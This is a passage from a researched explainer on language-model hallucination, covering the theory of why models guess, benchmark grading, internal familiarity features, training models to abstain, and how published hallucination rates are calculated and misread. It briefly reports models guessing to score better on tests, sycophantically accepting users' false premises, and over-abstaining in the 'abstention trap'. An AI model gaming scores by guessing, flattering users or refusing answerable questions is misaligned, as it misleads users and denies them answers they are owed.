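and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. The long term allows for chance. With a million examples it takes almost 12 percentage points off the bound, and with a billion about half a point. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already proved a related result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but it did not cover questions or the option of abstaining.

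The theorem about rare facts helps explain why models make errors about birthdays but seldom about countries' capitals. It doesn't explain fake citations, the standard example of invented content, as well. Researchers publicise their work, so a paper's title usually appears on a personal page, in a CV and in other papers' reference lists. Few titles should therefore appear only once, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and suggest that neural networks may store such facts badly, since a database filled from the same training data would be more reliable, but they don't measure this.

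Poor storage is one of a wider class of errors in which the data contains the pattern but the model can't represent it well. A model receives "DEEPSEEK" as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the letters hard to count. A better method can fix this where more facts would not. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes how DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, counted correctly by spelling the word letter by letter.

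### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. A guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point and no chance of losing one, so a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that abstains. The preprint examined ten widely used benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, which uses language models to grade responses to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions could still put "I don't know" at 3 or 4, below a "fair" answer with factual errors at 5 or 6.

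OpenAI illustrated the effect with two of its small models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy alone, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and his colleagues propose adding an instruction to each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

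p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the preprint misprints it as 2). A guess with a 50% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, and abstaining scores 0, so the model should abstain. With an 80% chance the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and it should answer. Setting t to 0 removes the penalty and gives the ordinary accuracy score.

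The table applies the rule to OpenAI's two models, per 100 questions. Nobody had told either model about a penalty, so the scores show how the choice of grading rule changes the comparison, not how well the models would have adapted to the penalty.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
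| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |

Some exams, including national ones, have long deducted marks for wrong answers. The new part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question itself, and to do this in the main benchmarks instead of in separate hallucination tests. A model that follows the instruction can then guess when guessing won't hurt its score and hold back when it would. If the penalty isn't stated, either a cautious model or a bold one can look better, depending on how large a penalty the test happens to use.

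For the Nature version, the team tested whether such grading would favour a simple method for reducing errors. In this method, a model answers each question twice, checks whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The team tested it on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Under the usual instructions, correct answers fell from 71% to 61% for Gemini and from 37% to 34% for Claude. The published scores imply that wrong answers fell further, from about 28% to 9% for Gemini and from about 30% to 20% for Claude. Grading on accuracy would therefore discourage use of the method. When the questions stated how answers would be scored, the method raised every model's score at every penalty tested.

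The same test showed that the models were overconfident. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 for an error, all four scored below zero without the extra check, so each would have done better by never answering. Telling them the penalty made them abstain more often, but not often enough.

The claim that grading keeps hallucination going is harder to show. The experiment shows that accuracy scores would make one useful method look bad, but it doesn't show that a developer ever rejected a method for that reason. OpenAI also released gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy on SimpleQA, so a company can evidently accept a small loss on a benchmark for fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot a question, so a model that abstains well when a test states one could still guess in ordinary use.

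### Signals inside the model

A model can abstain at the right times only if its computation differs between subjects it has learned about and subjects it hasn't. Two research teams found such a difference. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), Javier Ferrando and colleagues examined Google's small Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, a technique that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. Some features became active when the model read the name of a film, city, song or athlete that it could answer questions about, and others when the name was unfamiliar. Strengthening the "unfamiliar" features made the model decline questions about famous people, and strengthening the "familiar" ones made it invent details about people who didn't exist.

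In 2025, Anthropic reported a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku after tracing the model's computation. Features that make the model decline a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about "Michael Batkin", an invented name. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names in the Batkin question, the model claimed that he played chess.

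The mechanism can also misfire without interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Anthropic suggests that his name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, although the model had no reliable memory of his papers. This may partly explain the puzzle about citations, since a well-known author or much-studied subject can suppress the refusal even when the model has no reliable memory of the particular title.

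These experiments are better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, because the answers changed when the researchers changed the signal. However, they cover simple questions about named things in older models, and later work suggests that no single control will suit every model. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) tested ten open models from five families. Raising one setting from 1 to 3 cut the paper's error measure from 38% to about 15% in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but only from 43% to 41% in a Gemma model of the same size. At a setting of 1,000, the measure returned to or near its starting value in every model except the two Gemma models, where it fell further.

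### Is hallucination inevitable?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli proved that every language model must hallucinate on some questions. Their proof, which resembles a classic one about the limits of computation, starts with a numbered list of every possible model. They then define the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong on at least one question, however much training data it received.

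In the proof, a hallucination is any difference between a model's output and the correct answer. This is close to the broad sense of hallucination as wrong output, but it also includes "I don't know", because that differs from the correct answer.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues in reply that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates, using a database of fixed questions and answers, a calculator for well-formed sums, and an instruction to reply "I don't know" to everything else. Both this claim and the proof hold because they define hallucination differently. The proof shows that no model can answer everything correctly, but the paper counts only false statements as hallucinations and treats abstaining as valid, so a model can avoid hallucinating by answering less.

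Kalai's own bound allows for such a system through δ. Suppose the training data always gives people's dates of birth, but a model replies "I don't know" to every question about them. All of its output lies above the cut-off and none of the training data does, so δ is 1. The right-hand side of the bound then falls slightly below zero, so the bound no longer requires any errors. The model avoids errors because it no longer imitates its data, which also makes it miscalibrated in the technical sense. For this reason, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls hallucination inevitable only for "base models", which have only been pretrained.

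Errors that never stop can still become very rare. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies an abstract version of the problem, in which an algorithm sees examples from an unknown language and must produce new valid strings. It proves that for some collections of languages, no algorithm can stop after a finite number of errors, but one can make its error rate shrink to zero. For other collections, no algorithm succeeds even if it is allowed an arbitrarily high rate of hallucination. Errors that a theorem shows to be inevitable could therefore occur in one answer in ten or one in ten billion, and someone choosing a chatbot needs to know the rate.

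Letting a model look things up also reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. A search can find a birthday that the model never learned, but only if someone has published it. Otherwise, the system still has to abstain or guess. OpenAI adds that knowing when to abstain can be easier than knowing the answer. For example, a small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, but one that has learned a little must estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

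### Training models to abstain

Developers can reward a model during training for declining to answer. They often use reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. For example, a correct answer might score 1, declining to answer 0 and an error −1. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the reward for declining controls the balance between accuracy and fewer hallucinations. A high reward can lead the model to decline questions it would have answered correctly.

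Training can also go wrong early if a model that gets most questions wrong soon gets more reward by declining nearly all of them. It then has little chance to learn which ones it could answer. *KARL* (2026) calls this the "abstention trap" and reports that a plain three-way reward caused a significant drop in accuracy early in training. Its own method, which accounts for what the model knows, did better on two small open models after training on 19,200 factual questions. Compared with prompting alone, it cut hallucinations by 38.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 20.3% for Qwen2.5 7B, and raised accuracy by 4.0% and 3.3%.

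These results suggest that a model can learn to abstain without giving fewer correct answers, but the comparison favors the method. The prompted models had no extra training on those questions, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from the practice rather than from learning when to abstain. A comparison with a model that had the same practice but no reward for abstaining would better show whether abstention reduces the number of correct answers.

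In one test, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) varied how many of the example runs used to train an agent that searches the web before answering ended in a refusal. With no refusals, the agent answered 53.0% of questions correctly and never abstained, so it was wrong on 47.0%. With 10% refusals, it answered 52.5% correctly, abstained on 10.9% and was wrong on 36.6%. Most users would probably accept losing half a point of accuracy to reduce wrong answers by about ten points.

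Adding more refusals made the results worse. At 30%, correct answers fell to 50.5% while the abstention rate stayed at 10.7%, so the agent made more errors than at 10%. The paper also tested a fixed reward for refusing. Raising it made the answers the agent did give more reliable but sharply reduced correct answers overall.

Papers disagree about how well developers can control a model's rate of answering. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* describes its reward as a direct and effective control. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) objects that each trained model is tied to one rate, and cites recent work in which different incentives produced nearly the same rate. The search agent results partly support both positions. Including refusals raised the abstention rate from zero to about 11%, but tripling their share from 10% to 30% left it almost unchanged.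 Raising the reward did shift the balance between answering and abstaining.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention* also explains why published results are hard to rank. In its example, one model has a hallucination rate of 0.05%, while another has a rate of 8% but higher accuracy, at 72%. The second might reach 99% accuracy if it gave only the 5% of answers it was most confident in, so these figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain. The paper proposes training a model for its task as usual and adding a separate confidence estimate. The same model could then be used in a hospital with a high confidence threshold and in a quiz app with a low one.

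### Errors that abstention leaves in place

Declining to answer reduces errors when a model is less confident on the questions it gets wrong. But models produce many wrong outputs with high confidence, and training them to decline more often does little to prevent these.

When a model names a former office-holder as the current one, everything in its training data may support that answer, so the answer can pass even a strict confidence threshold. So can a widely repeated myth. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that models copy factual errors from their training data, though later training reduces some of them, such as common misconceptions. The remedy for outdated facts is to give the model a current source and instruct it to prefer that source over what it learned in training.

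A model that is given a source can still get the answer wrong by misreading it. When asked for a company's profit, it may take the figure from the wrong row of a table or report last year's figure as this year's. Because the page contains a precise figure, nothing prompts the model to say "I don't know". Getting better at recognizing which subjects it knows would not help the model catch this error, but carefully comparing its answer with the page would. Measured error rates fall when models can search the web, but some of the remaining errors are misreadings.

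Reasoning errors are a partial exception. A model can add up a column wrongly or draw a conclusion that doesn't follow, even when all the facts it started from are right. *KARL* reports fewer hallucinations on two reasoning tests after training a model only on factual questions, so some of the tendency to abstain carried over. A model trained with a simple right-or-wrong reward never abstained on those tests. But a model is unlikely to abstain when it is confident in a faulty step.

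A model can give a wrong answer because the user's question contains a mistake. Suppose a trial had no untreated group, and a user asks, "Since the trial had an untreated group, how large was the effect?" The model may accept the premise and give a figure, although it would have described the trial correctly if asked about its design. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. Companies tune chatbots partly on people's ratings of answers, and people can prefer agreement to correction. Since the model may have learned the right fact, it needs to correct the user, because declining to answer would leave the mistake uncorrected.

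Sometimes the question is unclear. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. Every sentence in the answer may be true and well supported. Asking which kind of phone the user meant would help them more than saying "I don't know" or giving a more confident answer.

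## How a hallucination rate is calculated

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 factual questions. The model answers 60 correctly and 10 wrongly, and says it doesn't know the other 30. If "hallucination" means any wrong answer, the model's hallucination rate could be 10%, 14% or 25%, depending on what the tester divides by.

| Divide the 10 wrong answers by | Result | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
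| All questions (right, wrong and abstained) | 10/100 = 10% | How often a question leads to a wrong answer |
| Attempts (right and wrong) | 10/70 = 14% | How often an answer is wrong when the model gives one |
| Responses that were not correct (wrong and abstained) | 10/40 = 25% | How often the model answers wrongly when it fails to give the right answer |

A company planning a website chatbot might care most about the share of all questions answered wrongly, since it wants to know how many customers will get wrong information. A customer who has just received an answer cares more about the share of attempted answers that are wrong. Dividing wrong answers by all responses that were not correct measures a model's tendency to guess when it should have abstained, and the result can be very different from the other two. A model that never abstains and gets 99 of 100 questions right has a rate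 of 1% by the first two measures but 100% by the third, because its only response that was not correct was a wrong answer.

### Wrong claims and wrong answers

A question with a one-word answer produces a single claim. Longer answers contain many, so a tester can count either the wrong claims or the answers that contain at least one. Let p be the share of claims that are wrong and n the number of claims in an answer. If errors are independent, meaning that one wrong claim makes another neither more nor less likely, all n claims are right with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the answer contains at least one error is therefore

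1 − (1 − p)^n

If 2% of claims are wrong, the chance that a 20-claim answer contains at least one error is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. A developer could therefore truthfully report that 98% of its model's claims are correct, while a critic reported that a third of its answers contain an error. At the same error rate per claim, the chance rises from about 10% for an answer with five claims to 64% for one with 50.

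Errors are rarely independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name will probably get the birthplace, employer and publications wrong together. Subjects also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model makes no errors on familiar subjects but gets 4% of its claims wrong on obscure ones, and half of its answers are about each. Overall, 2% of its claims are still wrong, but about 28% of 20-claim answers contain an error, compared with 33% if every claim independently had a 2% chance of being wrong.

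The share of answers that contain an error can vary widely with how the errors are distributed. If 2% of claims are wrong and each answer makes 20 claims, answers contain 0.4 errors on average. If no answer had more than one error, 40% of answers would contain one. If the errors all fell in answers that were entirely wrong, only 2% would. Evaluators therefore can't calculate the rate per answer from the rate per claim alone and have to count the answers that contain errors.

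Counting claims also takes judgement. "The bridge opened in 1972 and cost $4 million" can be counted as one claim or two, so if only the cost is wrong, the sentence's error rate is either 100% or 50%. Adding obvious truths to an answer can lower the error rate per claim without removing any errors.

In some tests, padding an answer doesn't offset a hallucination. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, describes such a rule for Harvey LAB-AA, in which agents produce legal documents. Judges compare each document with the task's source files, and a single material hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero.

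### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis also runs AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test of factual knowledge that produces one of the hallucination rates quoted in the press. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or removed ambiguous ones. The team tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the questions were hard enough.

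The models are told to give only the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. A second model grades each response. One question asks for the heat content of coal coke, in millions of British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is graded partially correct because it is accurate but not detailed enough, and "28.0" is graded incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a source, the question counts as not attempted.

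Artificial Analysis therefore calls any wrong answer a hallucination, whether the model made up a name or misremembered a decimal. It makes an exception when the model expresses doubt. In one example given to the grader, a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, but that it could have been either of two philosophers. The grader must mark this as not attempted. The test is close in that respect to the definition of Kim and colleagues, who count only confident errors.

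The grading instructions count "1.5" as incorrect when the reference answer is version "1.5.0" of a software package, although the reply is closer to incomplete than false. They also require a number to match the reference to its last significant figure, yet accept a height of 1.75 metres when the reference is 1.73. Such cases may affect few questions, but they show that grading even one-line answers takes some interpretation.

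From the grades, Artificial Analysis calculates three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly. The other two are

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers, as in the 25% result above. Partially correct answers count only in the denominator, so a model can lower its rate by being vague. The net score runs from −100 to 100 and is zero for a model that is right as often as it is wrong. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, as with a penalty of 1 under Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

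The model in the 100-question example would have a net score of 60 − 10 = 50. Jackson and colleagues contrast their score with "correct given attempt", a measure that earlier benchmarks used. In the example, that measure is 60/70, or 86%, and the other 14% of attempts were wrong.

### Finding the share of all questions answered wrongly

None of the three published figures is the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly, but any two of them are enough to calculate it. Let A be accuracy, H the hallucination rate, S the net score divided by 100, and W the share of all questions answered wrongly. Then

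W = A − S = H × (1 − A)

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current version, gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46 at its highest effort setting. The model therefore gave wrong answers to about 68 − 46 = 22% of all questions. Its hallucination rate is that 22% divided by the 32% of questions it did not answer correctly, or about 69%.

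For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the same page gives a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. With accuracy missing, the two equations combine into

W = H × (1 − S) / (1 + H)

which is 0.11 × 0.46 / 1.11, or about 5%. Carbon's accuracy works out at about 59%. Because the published figures are rounded, Carbon's share of wrong answers could be anywhere from 4.3% to 4.8%, and Fable's from 21% to 23%.

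The table applies the same arithmetic to several models. An asterisk marks a calculated figure, and all figures except the net scores are percentages. Because of rounding, the first three columns of figures don't always add up to 100.

| Model and date | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, November 2025 | 16 | 22* | 62* | 26 | −6* |
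| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36 | 31* | 33* | 48 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57 | 37* | 6* | 86* | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 46* | 20* | 35* | 36 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, April 2026 | 55* | 22* | 22* | 50 | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67 | 24* | 9* | 73* | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, November 2026 (v1.1) | 68 | 22* | 10* | 69* | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 (v1.1) | 59* | 5* | 37* | 11 | 54 |

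Fable 5.1 knew more of the answers than Carbon but made more than four times as many errors. Which is better depends on how much harm an error does. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version of the score could take off half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full point. Fable would then score 57 and Carbon 56, a tie given the rounding. If the deduction were three points, Carbon would lead by about 45 to 2. Fable might suit someone who can easily check its answers, but Carbon is the better choice for someone who will act on them unchecked.

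### Results since November 2025

When Artificial Analysis launched the test on 16 November 2025, most models gave more wrong answers than right ones. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the launch announcement, listed Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 as the only exceptions. Even the leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, was right on 36% of questions and wrong on about 31%.

Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a net score of 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of the 40 models tested by then had scored above zero. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 54% and its hallucination rate 88%, so it got about 40% of all questions wrong. That was nine or ten points more than the previous leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, but Gemini 3 Pro scored higher because its share of right answers was about 18 points larger.

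Later models improved on both counts. In late April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* showed Gemini 3.1 Pro in the lead with a net score of 33, which implies that it was wrong on about 22% of questions. A later version of the page showed GPT-6 Astra leading with 44 by early September. Astra was not among the top three models for accuracy, and the third had 65%, so Astra was wrong on at most about 21% of questions. GPT-5.5, the best OpenAI model in April, was wrong on about 37% of the same set.

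In October, Artificial Analysis replaced its set of 6,000 questions with version 1.1, which has 3,000. The company removed questions that nearly all strong models could answer, along with the 600 it had published. It also added new questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and that most models score lower on v1.1 because the questions changed. Fable 5.1's net score instead rose from 43 to 46.

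Removing easy questions lowers a model's scores even if its answers stay the same. In the 100-question example, removing 30 questions that the model answered correctly leaves 30 right answers, 10 wrong answers and 30 abstentions. The model's net score falls from 50 to 29, and the share of all questions it answered wrongly rises from 10% to 14%. Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate stays at 25% because it excludes correct answers, which is an advantage when testers replace old questions with harder ones.

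The gap between Astra's 44 in September and Carbon's 54 in November therefore doesn't measure two months of progress. A fairer comparison is between Carbon and Fable 5.1, which were tested on the same version. Their rates of wrong answers (about 5% and 22%) differ by much more than rounding could explain.

### How a low rate can mislead

In the September table, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. The "1B" in its name stands for about a billion parameters, while Elon Musk has put the size of Grok 4 at 3 trillion. A model that small is unlikely to know many answers to questions written for experts, so it probably got its low rate by declining to answer nearly all of them.

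A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have a hallucination rate of zero. Its net score would also be zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. Artificial Analysis now also includes the test in its overall Intelligence Index, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations. The program would get full marks for avoiding hallucinations and none for accuracy.

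A low hallucination rate can still be valuable in a model with little factual knowledge. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such models may suit systems with a search tool, because a model that detects when it lacks an answer can look it up.

A model's hallucination rate can also rise when it learns more. Suppose the model in the 100-question example learns 30 more of the answers, and now gets 90 right and 8 wrong and abstains on 2. It makes fewer errors than before, but its hallucination rate rises from 25% to 80%, because only 10 responses are now not correct, and 8 of those are wrong answers rather than abstentions.

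The results for Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5.1 on the original questions are a real example of this. The two models gave wrong answers to nearly the same share of all questions, 22% for Haiku and 24% for Fable. Yet Haiku's hallucination rate was 26% and Fable's was about 73%. Fable also gave four times as many right answers. If we leave out partially correct answers, 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong, compared with 26% of Fable's, so a user could trust Haiku's answers much less despite its lower hallucination rate.

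GPT-5.5 also combines broad knowledge with a high hallucination rate, but in its case the rate reflects a real fault. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model had the highest accuracy of any at the time and a hallucination rate of 85.53%, against 36.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 answered almost every question and was wrong on 37% of all questions, nearly twice the share for Opus 4.7.

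The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. The most common mistake is to read it as the share of all answers that are wrong. Another DeepLearning.AI article, *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, defined the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then gave Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Those can't both be shares of the same total, since they add up to 142%. The wrong answers are 88% of the 46% of questions that the model did not answer correctly, or about 40% of all questions.

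Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, makes the same mistake with Grok, writing that it hallucinated on roughly 22% of the questions. The April results page gives 22% as the share of Grok 4.20's not-correct responses that were wrong. If Grok got half the questions right, it was wrong on 11% of all the questions.

Voss's headline figure for Carbon may be wrong for a different reason. At the start of November, Artificial Analysis listed Carbon at 11% and another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, at 4%. Voss cites an update of 7 November, so Carbon's rate may have changed by then, or the article may have given Argon's rate as Carbon's.

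TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a hallucination rate of 91% and explained that the model will almost always bluff when it doesn't know the answer. Without that explanation, a reader might conclude that nine in ten of the model's answers were false.

Even the share of all questions answered wrongly doesn't predict how often a model will be wrong in daily use. The AA-Omniscience questions are deliberately hard and all in English, and the models have to answer from memory. Someone who asks mostly about well-known subjects, or who lets the model search the web, could see far fewer errors than the test suggests. The test also doesn't cover summarizing long documents that a user uploads, such as contracts.

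## Error rates in summaries, cited answers, news and professional work

At work, people often give a model a document or let it search, then need to know whether its output matches the source. Published error rates for longer answers range from about 1% to more than 90%. OpenAI's GPT-5 has rates near both ends of that range because the tests differ in their tasks and in what counts as an error.

### Summaries of a supplied document

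Summaries are the easiest of these tasks to judge because testers can check them against the document the model was given. Vectara, which sells retrieval software, has ranked models on summaries since 2023. It gives each model articles to summarize, then uses its own detection model to score how well each summary agrees with its article. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination and publishes each model's hallucination rate.

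The error rates here measure unsupported content, which includes additions as well as contradictions, so a true addition can count against a model but an omission doesn't. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) found that models often add or contradict information even when they have a relevant document.

In 2025 Vectara replaced the articles. According to Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, the leading models had bunched at the top of the old ranking. The new set has more than 7,700 articles instead of 1,000, mixes simple and complex texts, and covers fields such as law, medicine and finance. The larger size alone makes the ranking more precise. If the detector flags 1% of a model's 1,000 summaries, chance could move that figure by about 0.6 percentage points either way. With 7,700 summaries, the margin is about 0.2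 points.

The bunching suggests that summarizing simple articles was no longer a hard test for the best models, at least by this measure. The old and new rates can't be compared directly, and neither can scores on the two versions of AA-Omniscience. A higher rate on the new leaderboard therefore doesn't mean that models have got worse, and only results on the same articles can show whether the rate has fallen.

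Very low error rates also depend on the detector. If it wrongly flags one sound summary in 100, a model that makes no errors will still have a measured rate of 1%. A gap of a few tenths of a percentage point between two leading models may reflect the detector's mistakes more than any difference between the models.

### Cited answers over several turns

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether the sources that models cite exist and support the claims they are cited for. The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research, and 200 on coding. One research question asks how survival analysis handles incomplete observations, and one coding question asks for five Scala libraries that do a particular networking job.

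A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite a source for factual claims.

For the legal, research and medical questions, software extracts the cited claims from each answer and samples up to five. It searches for each cited work and retrieves the full text where it can, including PDFs. A judge model then checks whether the work exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. In one of the paper's examples, a model said that the SimpleQA benchmark's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge and cited a real paper on the benchmark. The cited paper requires answers that don't change over time.

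To limit costs, the team used 100 of the 250 questions in each of these three domains, which gives at most 1,500 claims per model and domain. Programs seldom cite sources, so in coding the team counted a whole response as a hallucination if it installed or imported a package that doesn't exist, or called a nonexistent function or option.

Outside coding, then, the rate is the share of claims that are unsupported. It counts a true statement as an error if it cites the wrong paper, and leaves out false statements that have no citation. The table gives the percentages for the two models the team tested both with and without web search. "Thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

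| Domain | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Coding | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, from 60% to 30%, but more than nine-tenths of that drop came from the research and medical questions. With search, Opus 4.5's coding rate rose by about three points and GPT-5.2's legal rate rose by about two, though both increases are small enough to be chance. The average is an odd measure because it combines shares of claims with shares of whole responses. The project's website, HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, gives a rate of roughly 30% for both models with search, which understates GPT-5.2's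 rate of 38.2%.

At a rate of 30% per claim, an answer with five cited claims would contain at least one unsupported claim about 83% of the time if errors were independent. The true share is probably lower because errors cluster, but readers can still expect to find unsupported claims regularly.

#### Bad references and good references misused

For research questions, Fan and colleagues report separate failure rates for the two checks. With search, Opus 4.5's nonexistent or wrong references fell from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, and claims that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. These figures overlap because a paper that doesn't exist can't support a claim. Subtracting the rate of bad references from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims whose reference was sound but did not support them. An asterisk marks figures calculated this way, and all figures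 are percentages of claims.

| Model, research questions | Bad reference | Sound reference, unsupported claim | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1 | 47.2* | 24.7* |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 6.4 | 46.2* | 47.4* |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4* | 16.0* |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0 | 22.6* | 70.4* |

Search cut GPT-5.2's rate of bad references from 28% to 6% but barely changed the share of claims that cited a real source that didn't support them. A user who only checks that each reference is real might think search had nearly solved the problem, while a user who reads the sources would find that about half of the claims still failed. As in the disagreement over the stimulant trial, both users would be correct about what they counted.

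Opus 4.5 did much better on this second kind of error, but part of its lead may come from the sources it cited. It cited more encyclopaedia pages, while GPT more often retrieved research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved, so a model could cite a suitable paper with access to little more than its title and a summary. A researcher who wants primary sources might not prefer an answer that relies on encyclopaedias, even if its sources support it better.

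How often models invent references can depend on the task. Queen and Zou, who found that newer models rarely fabricate citations, asked for short literature reviews. Fan and colleagues, whose figure for bad references was 38.6%, asked models to cite a source for their factual claims and based half of the research questions on papers with only 5 to 30 citations. They also counted real works with wrong details as bad references.

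#### How far to trust the judge

Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten research answers. They agreed on 93.5% of the references and 92.5% of the decisions about support. The automated judge matched their agreed labels on 97.0% of the references and 87.9% of the support decisions. Deciding whether a paper supports a sentence is therefore hard for people too, and a difference of a few points between two models means little. But the judge's mistakes on about 12% of claims could not have produced a fall from 84% to 30%. The team compared the judge with people only on research questions, so its accuracy on law and medicine is less certain.

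The choice of task has a much larger effect. LongFact, an older benchmark, also splits long answers into claims, but it covers well-documented topics and checks each claim against the web instead of a cited source. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models have error rates of around 1% on LongFact, even without browsing. GPT-5's error rate on HalluHard averaged 71.8%.

OpenAI's 2025 measurements also varied widely. In *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, which covers LongFact and a similar test called FActScore, five models had rates from 0.6% to 5.7%. In *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, seven models had rates from 0.8% to 37.7%. A rate of 1% on famous subjects is a poor guide to the rate on obscure ones.

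#### Newer models, longer conversations and obscure facts

Without search or thinking, the average error rate fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2, with drops in all four domains. With thinking, it fell from 64.8% to 53.8%. This is good evidence of a fall because the questions and the judge stayed the same. The paper predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so it can't show whether the fall continued through 2026.

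More reasoning did not always lower the hallucination rate. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every effort setting. Fan and colleagues point out that models that reason more also write longer answers with more references, which gives them more chances to make errors.

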